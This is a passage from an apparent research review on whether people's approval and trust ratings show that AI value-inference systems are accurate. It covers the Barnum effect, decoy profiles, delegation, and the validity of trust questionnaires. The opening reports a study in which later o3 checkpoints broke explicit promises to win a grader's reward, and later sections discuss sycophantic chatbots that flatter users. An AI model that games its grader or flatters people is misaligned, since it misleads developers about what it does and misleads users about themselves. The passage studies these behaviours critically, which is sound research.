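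A model may also learn to aim for a good score directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A model that aims for a high score from its "grader", their term for whatever scores its outputs, is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

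To separate them, the researchers took two copies of the same version and trained each on made-up documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise in order to finish.

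A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed would score well.

If developers trained a value inference system on people's acceptance of their profiles, it could similarly learn to predict which profiles people accept. Those profiles might be accurate for most people, but someone whose real priorities are embarrassing or hard to recognise might accept an inaccurate profile or reject an accurate one. This is an extrapolation, because the grader in these experiments was an automated scorer, not a person judging their own profile.

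### Descriptions that fit anyone

People tend to accept vague, general descriptions of personality as if they applied specifically to them. Psychologists call this the Barnum or Forer effect, and Forer's original work on it dates from 1949. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the idea to AI. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) notes that the effect appears when people are inclined to accept positive feedback about themselves, so the descriptions they accept are often both vague and flattering.

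Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested whether people believe invented AI predictions about themselves. Their 238 participants filled in assessments and played an investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

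The researchers' statistical model estimates the perceived validity of a favourable AI prediction at 5.10 out of 7 for its reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Perceived personalisation was 0.23 points higher, although the predictions contained no real insight into the person. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI for validity, while personality psychology scored about the same.

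Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones. Favourable content gave them no better reason to believe a prediction, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of how much a pleasant message can add to perceived accuracy.

People may be easier to fool about the future than about what they value now. Participants in the experiment could not check how their investments would turn out, but Amber can compare her profile with her reasons for voting as she did. The study also didn't test genuine predictions, so we do not know whether participants would have found those even more convincing.

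Shang and colleagues compared personalised replies with generic ones. For each of ten workplace situations, participants saw three unlabelled replies and rated how well each matched the way they would communicate. The reply based on the system's profile of them averaged 3.33 out of 5. A reply written with no personal information averaged 3.09, and one based on the participant's own questionnaire answers averaged 2.95. The system's profile therefore added only 0.24 points over the generic reply, although 3.33 on its own might have looked like moderate success at capturing someone's style.

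The chatbot study described earlier supports the same interpretation. Its random persona also got middling ratings, even though it wasn't based on any information about the participant. In both cases, much of the score came from output that was reasonable for almost anybody.

Some value profiles are more exposed to this problem than others. "You care about fairness, but you also want people to make their own choices" would suit most of the participants in a consultation. A strict ranking of five values is less likely to suit so many people, since there are 120 possible orders. But if most people in the group put safety first, a system could still win a lot of approval by giving everyone the same typical ranking, without having learned anything about individuals.

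People can also approve of a profile when the system has no evidence for it. When Shang and colleagues' system found no examples of a behaviour in a person's messages, it gave a default rating that treated the behaviour as absent, which for anger was 1 out of 5. One participant, whose own rating was 1.75, readily agreed and said they had never been angry at work. This may well be true, but the participant's agreement does not make the system's reasoning any better.

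### Fluency and persuasive explanations

The evidence that fluent writing raises approval is weaker. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies were sycophantic and whether their style was warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Style alone had no significant effect on quality ratings, trust or willingness to use the model again. It only slightly changed how much sycophancy affected moral trust.

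Warmth is different from fluency, and both styles were competently written, so an awkward or confusing reply might have done worse. The claim that polish alone wins people over still needs evidence, however likely it seems. Jacovi and Miller's example of a user who trusts a model because of its smart interface is hypothetical.

A persuasive explanation is a more serious concern for value inference, because human-in-the-loop systems often show people the reasons for a result and ask them to reconsider. The student who began to doubt his answer about national security after reading the AI's explanation is a worrying case. Shang and colleagues' study gives some idea of how often people change their minds. Participants reviewed the system's ratings of 23 aspects of their communication, together with the evidence for each. The researchers sorted the 411 reviews as follows:

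| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system from the start | 141 | 34% |
| Disagreed and kept their own rating | 142 | 35% |
| Settled on something in between | 42 | 10% |
| Adopted the system's rating | 31 | 8% |
| Unclear | 55 | 13% |

When participants initially disagreed with the system, they kept their own rating about twice as often as they changed it, so they were clearly not accepting whatever the system told them. The 73 reviews in which they changed their rating are harder to interpret. Some participants remembered real incidents they had forgotten, which is a good reason to change a rating. But the system showed no deliberately bad evidence, so we cannot tell how often a convincing but wrong explanation would also have changed their ratings.

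### Calibrated trust

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people approve of wrong profiles. Trust is calibrated when people accept right inferences and reject wrong ones, so people can trust too much or too little.

Here is an invented example. People accept 90% of the accurate profiles that system A shows them, and 80% of its decoys, which are deliberately wrong. With system B, people accept 80% of the accurate profiles and 20% of the decoys. Suppose that 70 out of every 100 profiles that each system normally produces are accurate, and that people accept its ordinary mistakes as often as they accept decoys. The results would be:

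| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference right** | Warranted approval: A 63, B 56 | Unwarranted rejection: A 7, B 14 |
| **Inference wrong** | Mistaken approval: A 24, B 6 | Warranted rejection: A 6, B 24 |

People approve 87% of system A's profiles and 62% of system B's, so A scores much higher on satisfaction. But 24 of A's 87 approved profiles are wrong, compared with 6 of B's 62. A public body that used only approved profiles would get four times as many wrong ones from A as from B.

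One way to measure discrimination is to subtract the acceptance rate for decoys from the rate for accurate profiles. This gives 10 percentage points for A and 60 for B. Another is to divide one rate by the other, which shows how much an approval should change our confidence:

odds that an approved profile is right = odds before approval × (acceptance rate if right / acceptance rate if wrong)

Before approval, the odds that a profile is right are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Approval multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for A and by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The chance that a profile is right therefore rises from 70% to 72% for A and to 90% for B. People approve A's output more often, but their approval provides almost no evidence that it is right.

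Some people accept nearly everything and others are hard to please, which makes simple differences between acceptance rates difficult to compare. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, offers a measure that separates this general generosity from discrimination:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for accurate profiles) − z(acceptance rate for decoys)

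Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A's d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, and B's is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A d′ of 0 would mean people could not tell accurate profiles from decoys.

B still has a drawback, since people reject twice as many of its accurate profiles. Whether this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Asking Amber another question wastes a minute of her time, but removing her from the consultation could be worse than letting a small error through.

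The assumption about ordinary mistakes is also optimistic. A system's real mistakes usually have some basis in what a person said, so they may be more plausible than decoys. People might therefore reject most decoys and still approve many real mistakes.

Another problem is that people who correct a system may assume their corrections have improved it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, examined this with an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava in a simple grid world. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program replaced the agent with whichever of several nearby alternatives agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers told participants that the new agent could be better or worse than the old one.

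Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged the change more accurately when they saw the old and new agents side by side in a situation chosen to show how their performance differed. At the end, participants also chose whether they or the agent should play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. Researchers can use this choice to check whether people rely on an agent as much as their stated opinion of it suggests.

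The same approach would suit Amber. After she corrects her profile, her agent could show her a proposal it would now vote on differently, instead of only telling her that it has updated her values.

### Stated trust and actual influence

Even a well-calibrated trust rating would be of limited use if people's stated trust in a system had little to do with how the system affects them. Several experiments suggest that this can happen.

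In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read replies to an imagined dispute. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated the supposed human 0.56 points higher on performance trust and 1.09 points higher on moral trust. But the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their view of who was right, or their willingness to make amends.

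In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried warning people directly. All 2,610 participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that such validation can harm relationships and well-being.

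Both warnings lowered trust slightly, with effects on moral trust of 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly reduced participants' belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

The title overstates this. Warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 the researchers found for performance trust. The confidence intervals include reductions of about 0.2, which is larger than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The experiment shows that warnings do not reliably protect people, but it does not show that they have no effect on influence.

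In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed with an AI decision aid.

The two sycophancy experiments measured people's judgements and intentions, but not whether they later apologised to anyone. They are therefore evidence about influence more than about reliance in the strict sense of acting on a system's output. Influence alone is still a problem for value inference. Amber could say that she does not trust her profile and still describe her values differently after reading it. It would then be wrong to take her low trust score as evidence that the system had not influenced her.

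### When a careful person delegates to a misaligned agent

Trust and alignment can diverge even when a person makes no mistake. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* explains that whether delegation is rational depends on how accurate an agent's beliefs are and on its *reach*, meaning which decisions and options are open to it, as well as on how closely its values match the person's.

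Suppose first that a person would hand over any decision whatever. If she and the agent share the same values, this is rational only if she "totally trusts" the agent's beliefs:

E<sub>person</sub>[X | E<sub>agent</sub>(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

Whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least t, she must come to expect the same. If their values may differ, she must also be sure that her preferences would match the agent's if she knew what it believed and wanted. Almost no agent meets this standard.

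When delegation is more limited, as it usually is, the three factors can make up for one another. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. If she decides alone, she should always open it, for an average gain of 2. Bob knows a little more, because he learns one of the two values *not* in the box.

If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would sometimes avoid the −5, and delegating to him would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob sees every payoff from opening the box as either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes she would want closed and leaves closed some she would want open. Her average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she would get on her own, so she should not delegate.

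Access to better options can reverse this. In another example, Alice faces one of three boxes and gets an average of 0.67 by opening only those worth opening. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also has access to two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.90. Even if he charged her 1 for every decision, which is clearly not in her interest, she would still average 0.90, more than the 0.67 she gets by herself.

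Amber might be in a similar position. If a consultation contains 200 proposals and she has one free evening, she might delegate to an agent that slightly underrates fairness, because it reads everything and could represent her better than she could herself. She might also refuse to delegate to an agent that ranks her values perfectly, because it is bad at predicting what the proposed rules would do. Both choices would be reasonable, but neither would measure how accurately the system had inferred her values.

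This limits what a delegation rate can show outside an experiment. The triage studies partly avoided the problem because the researchers varied whose priorities a decision-maker followed and compared people's reactions. If a consultation only reported that 70% of citizens had let their agents vote, we could not tell how many trusted their profiles and how many were short of time.

### What the objection leaves standing

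These findings are a strong argument against using raw approval as a target, but a much weaker one against using informed approval, where people know what they are judging, see the evidence and have a real chance to reject a wrong answer.

People can often recognise flattery when somebody asks about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than mild ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a highly sycophantic chatbot was above about 99% of the ratings for mild ones. But when people are asked a general question about quality or trust, they can reward flattery without considering whether it is there. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people who know a chatbot may flatter them can still be swayed by it.

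Decoy profiles can test each part of the objection. If people accept a flattering but false profile as readily as an accurate one, flattery is driving their approval. A generic profile tests for the effect of vagueness in the same way, and a false profile with a well-written explanation tests for the effect of persuasion. If people reject all three decoys and accept the accurate profile, the sceptic needs another explanation for their approval.

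Relying on automatic metrics would not be safer. The grader in Højmark and colleagues' study was a program, and the models favoured what they predicted it would reward over what they predicted users or developers would want. In the GPT-4o case, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but the tests did not cover sycophancy. Expert testers sensed a problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to a simpler kind of human judgement.

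The sceptic is still right that a decoy test stops being reliable once developers train a system to pass it. The system may learn which profiles people can tell apart from decoys, in which case a high score would no longer show that it has inferred anyone's values correctly. The developers would then need new decoys and people who had not helped to train the system.

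## Whether trust questionnaires measure trust

Most of the trust scores in the earlier sections come from asking people how much they trust a system. Nobody can observe trust directly, so the answers might reflect something else, such as how much people like the system or how familiar they are with it. Whether a questionnaire measures trust depends on how its developers wrote the questions and what they tested afterwards.

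### How researchers build a scale

A scale is a set of questions or statements, called items, whose answers researchers combine into a score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, followed all the usual steps to build their Human-AI Trust Scale.

Sun and colleagues began by defining the *construct*, which is what their scale is supposed to measure. Older scales mostly treat trust in technology as confidence that it works. They argued that people trust a chatbot partly as they would trust a person, and wanted the scale to cover both kinds of trust.

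The researchers adapted 63 items from existing scales and added nine after interviewing 12 people and holding two focus groups. Experts reviewed the items, and the researchers tested the questionnaire to catch ambiguous wording. Later statistical analysis cannot reveal that a topic such as privacy matters if no item covers it.

Next, 1,546 people in China and the United States answered the items. The researchers used *exploratory factor analysis*, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A *factor* is the unobserved attitude that might explain such a group, and an item's *loading* shows how closely its answers follow the factor. After removing items that loaded weakly, loaded on several factors or repeated one another, they had 22 items in four groups:

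- *Affective trust* has six items, including "AI is my close friend".
- *Competence trust* has six, including "The AI is reliable".
- *Benevolence and integrity* has five, including one about whether the AI would keep a confidence.
- *Perceived risk* has five, including "The AI is deceptive".

Researchers name the factors, and the names can mislead. Calling an AI a close friend expresses attachment more than trust. Amber could be willing to let her agent vote for her without feeling friendship for it. Four of the five "perceived risk" items come almost word for word from an older scale, where they measured distrust.

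An exploratory analysis can pick up patterns that exist only in one sample. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a *confirmatory factor analysis* on 1,426 new people. In this analysis, researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check how well the model reproduces the correlations in the data. The four-factor model fit the new data fairly well.

A scale also needs *convergent validity*, meaning its scores correlate with measures of related things, and *discriminant validity*, meaning its scores don't correlate too strongly with measures of different things. Sun and colleagues' four factors showed discriminant validity, since no two correlated above .67.

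*Measurement invariance* means that the items work in the same way for different groups. If the Chinese word for "reliable" sounded weaker than the English one, for example, Chinese respondents would agree with it more readily and score higher without trusting AI more. Sun and colleagues found invariance between men and women but only partial invariance between the two countries. Their finding that Americans were less likely to be in the highest-trust group may therefore partly reflect how people in each country use the items.

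The evidence that the scale predicts behaviour is weaker. Scores correlated at .44 with how often people said they used generative AI and at .59 with how important they said it was to them. Both measures are self-reports too, and frequent use need not reflect trust. Sun and colleagues did not observe anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI's advice.

### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

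Most studies report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a scale is reliable. The formula is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. An item's variance measures how widely people's answers to it are spread, and the covariance of two items measures how much their answers vary together.

Suppose a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. The item variances add up to 4. The variance of the total score also includes the covariance of each of the six pairs, counted twice, so it is 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10. This gives

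α = 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8

which researchers usually consider good. If the items were unrelated, the total score would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 0.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. Twelve items with the same variances and covariances as the original four would give an alpha of 0.92, although the individual items would be no better.

A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent, but not what they measure. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, for example, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) explored the structure of their scale with 455 people and confirmed it with another 479. The final ten items cover "instrumental trust" (the AI works well), "relational trust" (it is caring and socially competent) and "transparency-grounded trust".

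The transparency items have the highest alpha of the three groups, 0.869. But all three items begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and continue with the AI explaining how it works, explaining its outputs or giving its sources. Someone who does not trust AI at all could strongly agree with all of them. The items probably measure a wish for transparency, and they do so consistently.

This affects the overall score, which is the average of the three parts. On the five-point scale, a sceptic who scores 2 for instrumental trust, 2 for relational trust and 5 for transparency gets an overall 3, the same as someone who scores 3 on each part. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three parts together, people with higher transparency scores tended to use AI less often and in fewer ways, the opposite of what one would expect if transparency were a form of trust.

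Lai and colleagues also dropped both of their items about integrity, because people's answers to them mostly followed their answers about competence. This was a reasonable statistical decision, but it left the trust scale with no item about whether the AI is honest.

Alpha can even be high when a scale measures two unrelated things. Suppose a scale has 12 items, each with a variance of 1, in two groups of six. The covariance between two items is 0.7 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The total score then has a variance of 54, so alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/54) = 0.85. A researcher who looked only at alpha could not tell that the items formed two groups.

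Reported reliabilities can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 for benevolence and integrity, but an omega, a related measure of consistency, of 0.97. The loadings in their results imply an omega of about 0.81. All 22 items together would give 0.97, so the calculation seems to have included items from the other factors. The same error affects the *average variance extracted*, the average share of the variation in a factor's items that the factor accounts for. They report 59% for benevolence and integrity, above the customary minimum of 50%, but their loadings give 46%.

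### Benevolence, integrity and a correlation of .966

Theories of trust often distinguish benevolence (a system means well) from integrity (it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles). In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that people's answers did not distinguish between the two.

Liu and colleagues told 403 Americans that a chatbot was either American or Chinese, although everyone talked to the same model. Before the conversation, participants completed an 11-item trust scale that Choung and colleagues had published in 2023. Liu and colleagues compared a three-factor model of the scale, with separate factors for competence, benevolence and integrity, to a two-factor model that combined benevolence and integrity as "human-like trust".

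In the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they shared about 93% of their variation (.966 squared). Benevolence accounted for only 66% of the variation in its own items, on average. A common rule is that a factor should share more variation with its own items than with another factor, so Liu and colleagues dropped the model.

The usual measures of fit could not have settled the matter:

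| Model | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary standard for good fit | at least .95 | at most .08 | below .06 |
| Liu and colleagues, three factors | .957 | .034 | .107 |
| Liu and colleagues, two factors | .955 | .035 | .106 |
| Liu and colleagues, two factors, revised | .978 | .028 | .076 |
| Lai and colleagues, three factors | .967 | .040 | .071 |
| Sun and colleagues, four factors | .956 | .045 | .055 |

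The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better a model does than one in which all the items are unrelated. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) relates the remaining misfit to the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model:

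RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

χ² is the total misfit, df (degrees of freedom) is the number of ways the model could have failed, and N is the number of people.

Both of Liu and colleagues' original models fit well by CFI and SRMR but poorly by RMSEA. These results are compatible. CFI compares a model with one that assumes the items are unrelated, and these items were so strongly correlated that almost any sensible grouping would do far better than that. SRMR was good because the average gap between the observed and predicted correlations was small. But the high RMSEA suggests that the models still missed some of the relationships among the items.

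Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to two benevolence items with nearly the same meaning, one about caring for people's well-being and one about sincere concern for their problems. They revised the two-factor model to allow for this overlap. The revised model's RMSEA is √(97.8/16,884) = .076, calculated from χ² = 139.8, df = 42 and N = 403. They call the model's fit excellent, which describes its CFI and SRMR better than its RMSEA. The revision makes sense, but they chose it after seeing the data, so it should be tested on new participants.

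Benevolence and integrity could still be different things despite a correlation of .966. Participants had only read a short description of an unfamiliar chatbot, so they probably answered both sets of items from one general impression. After a month with an agent, Amber might well decide that it is trying to help her but does not report her views honestly.

The label affected the two remaining factors differently. Participants rated the "Chinese" chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on human-like trust, but trusted its functionality the same. A single trust score would have obscured this difference. However, the label did not significantly affect how much the chatbot changed participants' opinions, so lower trust scores did not come with greater resistance to persuasion.

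### A trust scale made from words

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often has 12 items and predates modern chatbots by decades. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to base it on data instead of theory, but their data came from people rating words rather than systems.

Researchers had 120 students rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or to distrust. Another 30 people compared pairs of words for similarity. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. The statement "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love".

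Across the words, ratings for trust and distrust correlated at about −.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension, so one score would be enough. But this correlation describes the meanings of words. A person can love and hate the same brother, even though "love" and "hate" are opposites. To find out whether people can trust and distrust a system at once, researchers need to compare ratings of actual systems.

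Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and said it still needed validation. They suggested making a system perform worse and checking whether people relied on it less and gave it lower ratings. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers used the scale widely but did relatively little to validate it in the following 20 years.

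An expert review in George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction (2025) points out that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements for their trust scale, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This skew is a problem when a developer reports an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that people trust a system, but it matters less when researchers compare two systems on the same scale.

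Newer scales are not always an independent check on older ones. Hoffman and colleagues' *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reviews scales for trust in automation and finds some too specific to use elsewhere, such as one that asks whether a robot acts as part of a team. Hoffman and colleagues also developed a scale for AI systems that explain themselves. But *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out that this scale, like most of the others, builds on Jian and colleagues' original. If two scales share items, a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either measures trust.

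### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Five of the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire are about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers who want a single score reverse these answers, so that 7 becomes 1, and average them with the rest. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that this mixes two factors, trust and distrust, which Spain and colleagues had already found in 2008.

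*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. For example, the chatbot said that the sky is brown, or the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

The scale distinguished the accurate chatbot from the inaccurate one, with average trust scores of 4.57 and 2.00 out of 7. But a single factor fitted the answers badly, with a CFI of .887 and an RMSEA of .157. Using separate factors for trust and distrust clearly improved the fit, with a CFI of .952 and an RMSEA of .103, though that RMSEA is still poor.

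Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, but this probably overstates how closely the two are opposed. Everybody rated one good system and one bad one, which pushes trust and distrust scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video.

Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust scores (.41) than with distrust scores (−.17). If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations would be about the same size.

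The difference could matter in a consultation. Suppose Amber has only just heard of her agent and has no reason yet to trust or distrust it, so she scores 2 on both the trust items and the distrust items. Another participant finds his agent very capable but suspects that its makers want to steer his vote, so he scores 5 on trust and 6 on distrust. With the distrust items reversed, their overall scores are almost the same, 3.7 and 3.8, even though Amber needs some experience with her agent and the other participant needs to know who controls his.

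However, the two factors may only reflect how the items are worded. In *Distrust in (X)AI*, Scharowski and Perrig (2023) point out that all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, so someone who ticks 5 for every item agrees that a system is both reliable and deceptive. They cite earlier research in which careless answers from 10% of respondents were enough to distort a scale's factors. They also cite the view of Schoorman and colleagues that supposed measures of distrust are just reversed measures of trust.

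The same doubt applies to the results of Sun and colleagues, who identified six types of user, one of which combined high trust with high perceived risk. People of this type could be those who like an AI but worry about how a company will use what they tell it. But the group contained only 3.7% of people, and it would also include respondents who agree with everything. Attention checks may not have caught all of these respondents.

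McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but defend using a single score, partly because the alpha for all 12 items is high (0.94 in their first two studies). A high alpha is weak support for a single score, as the example of two unrelated groups of items shows. Their better argument is that trust and distrust could both depend on a broader attitude, but they did not test this.

Some questionnaire formats cannot settle whether they measure trust. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a scale with 18 items for cognitive trust and nine for emotional trust. For each item, people mark a point between two opposite words, which is quick but does not let them choose both ends.

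A more informative test would use positive and negative wording for both attitudes. For trust, the items could be "I would let this agent vote for me" and "I would hesitate to let this agent vote for me". For distrust, they could be "This agent is trying to steer me" and "This agent has no hidden aims". Answers that grouped by attitude would greatly strengthen the case for a separate distrust factor, but if they grouped by wording, the two factors would probably be an artefact. In the meantime, researchers lose nothing by reporting the two scores separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

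### A full scale or a single slider

Students in Bhat and colleagues' threat-searching game rated their trust on a slider after every site, giving 120 ratings each. Jian and colleagues' 12-item scale would have required 1,440 answers per student, and the later answers would probably have reflected boredom rather than trust.

McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a short version with three of the 12 items: being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In experiments with 182 and 180 people, participants rated assistants higher on both the short version and the full scale when the researchers described the assistants as more competent or more honest. Scores on both versions also predicted whether participants said they would follow the assistant's recommendations. Participants answered that question about an imagined situation, right after rating their trust,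 so they may have wanted to be consistent. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not the same as behaviour.

The short version has an alpha of 0.97. If its three items have equal variances, the average correlation between them is about 0.92, so people are answering almost the same question three times. A single item might do nearly as well for tracking overall trust, but neither Bhat and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues compared a repeated slider with the full scale.

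One answer is usually less reliable than several. In the earlier example, where the items correlated at 0.5, four items had a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for one. Averaging many slider ratings reduces random error, such as careless mouse movements. It does not help if people misunderstand the question in the same way each time, for instance by rating whether the last advice turned out to be right.

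The slider is better for finding out when trust changed. If Amber's slider drops after a message from her agent, the organisers will know which message lowered her trust, but not whether she thinks the agent misunderstood her or is hiding something. The full scale is better for finding out what kind of trust changed.

### What a scale for value inference would have to add

None of the studies in this section tested a questionnaire with people who were judging an account of their own values, so none of these scales has been validated for value inference. A high score could mean that Amber finds her agent competent and pleasant, but it would not show whether she trusts it to speak for her.

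Trust questionnaires could also measure trust in *fair representation*. Lai and colleagues ask whether an AI understands the user's needs, but Amber's agent could understand her perfectly and still tone down her views to make agreement easier. A better item would be "This agent would put my view forward even if most people disagreed with it".

Questionnaires also need separate items on privacy. Sun and colleagues ask whether people could confide in an AI without it telling others. That is a natural question about a friend, but in a consultation some information has to reach the organisers, so an item should specify who will see what, such as "The organisers will see only the comments I agreed to share".

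Lai and colleagues left privacy out of their scale because the people they interviewed were mostly concerned about privacy with companies and platforms, not with the AI itself. That is defensible for a general measure, but in value inference, a person who fears exposure may leave out the comment that best explains her vote, leaving the system with less evidence about her. The scale should therefore have separate questions about the agent and the organisers.

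The scale should also cover openness to correction, with items such as "If I said this agent had misunderstood me, it would change my profile". Solomon and colleagues found that people tend to assume their feedback has improved a system, so a high score might reflect only that assumption. Researchers should compare the score with what the agent does after a correction.

To check that these are separate kinds of trust, researchers could give different groups agents that each have one fault. One agent would misstate people's priorities, another would appear to share a private comment, and a third would ignore corrections. Participants would need to use the agent long enough to notice its fault, unlike the people in Liu and colleagues' study, who rated a chatbot before talking to it. Each fault should mainly lower the part of the score that corresponds to it. If every fault lowered all three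 parts equally, the scale would be measuring a general impression, and developers could not use it to find out what had gone wrong.

The researchers would then have to repeat the checks for each group taking part. If a language model handles a minority language poorly, speakers of that language may have learned to expect little from it. They might rate a worse profile as highly as everyone else rates a better one, and an organiser who compared average scores would conclude that the system served both groups equally well.

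## Whose satisfaction counts, and how much is enough

A consultation has to produce a profile of each participant and a single account of what the group values. Amber may approve her own profile, which puts fairness first, but object to the group ranking, which combines everyone's profiles and puts safety first. Her approval of the profile therefore cannot be counted as approval of the group ranking.

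At least four groups have a stake in that result:

- The *users* are the officials who read the system's output.
- The *participants* are people like Amber, whose values the system infers.
- The *people affected* live under the resulting rules, whether or not they took part. Schoolchildren are an example.
- The *body that acts* is the public authority that adopts the rules and has to answer for them.

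Their judgements can conflict. Officials may be delighted with a short, clear ranking that participants think leaves out most of what they said.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest songs, books or jobs, have a similar problem. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) point out in *De-centering the (Traditional) user* that the field has almost always evaluated these systems by how well they serve the person receiving the recommendations. They propose choosing goals and measures for each group of stakeholders. For a music service, these could be enjoyment for listeners, royalties and exposure for artists, revenue for the company and ticket sales for concert venues. The company might earn more by promoting already popular artists, which would make it harder for lesser-known ones to find an audience. Separate scores would reveal this even if a single combined score hid it.

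Burke and colleagues also include "downstream" stakeholders, such as the children who end up with books that a system recommended to their teachers. People who live under a rule but did not take part in the consultation are in much the same position. Both groups are easy to overlook because the system has no data about them. Burke and colleagues note that typical recommendation datasets contain little or nothing about anyone but the recipient.

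### Profile, result and procedure

Participants can judge their own profile, the group result and the procedure that led from one to the other. Amber might think her profile is accurate and the organisers treated her fairly, but that the group has its priorities wrong. Another participant might like the group result but resent that nobody told him the system would analyse his comments. Both could give the same overall satisfaction score.

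Even a question about the group result can be ambiguous. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared two "constitutions", lists of principles for an AI system to follow. They said which one they preferred personally and, separately, which one they preferred for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Amber might similarly want fairness first in her own life but accept a safety-first ranking as a basis for public rules.

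Approval of the group result cannot make up for inaccurate profiles of individuals. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donated kidneys, points out that combined preferences cannot represent a population if the models of its individual members are inaccurate. Random errors may partly cancel out in a large group, but errors that mostly affect one part of it, such as speakers of a minority language, will not.

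### What an average hides

In an invented example, ten participants rate two possible group rankings from 1 to 5. A safety-first ranking gets eight 5s and two 1s, while a compromise ranking gets ten 4s.

| | Safety-first ranking | Compromise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 |
| Share of people rating it 4 or 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Share of people rating it 5 | 80% | 0% |

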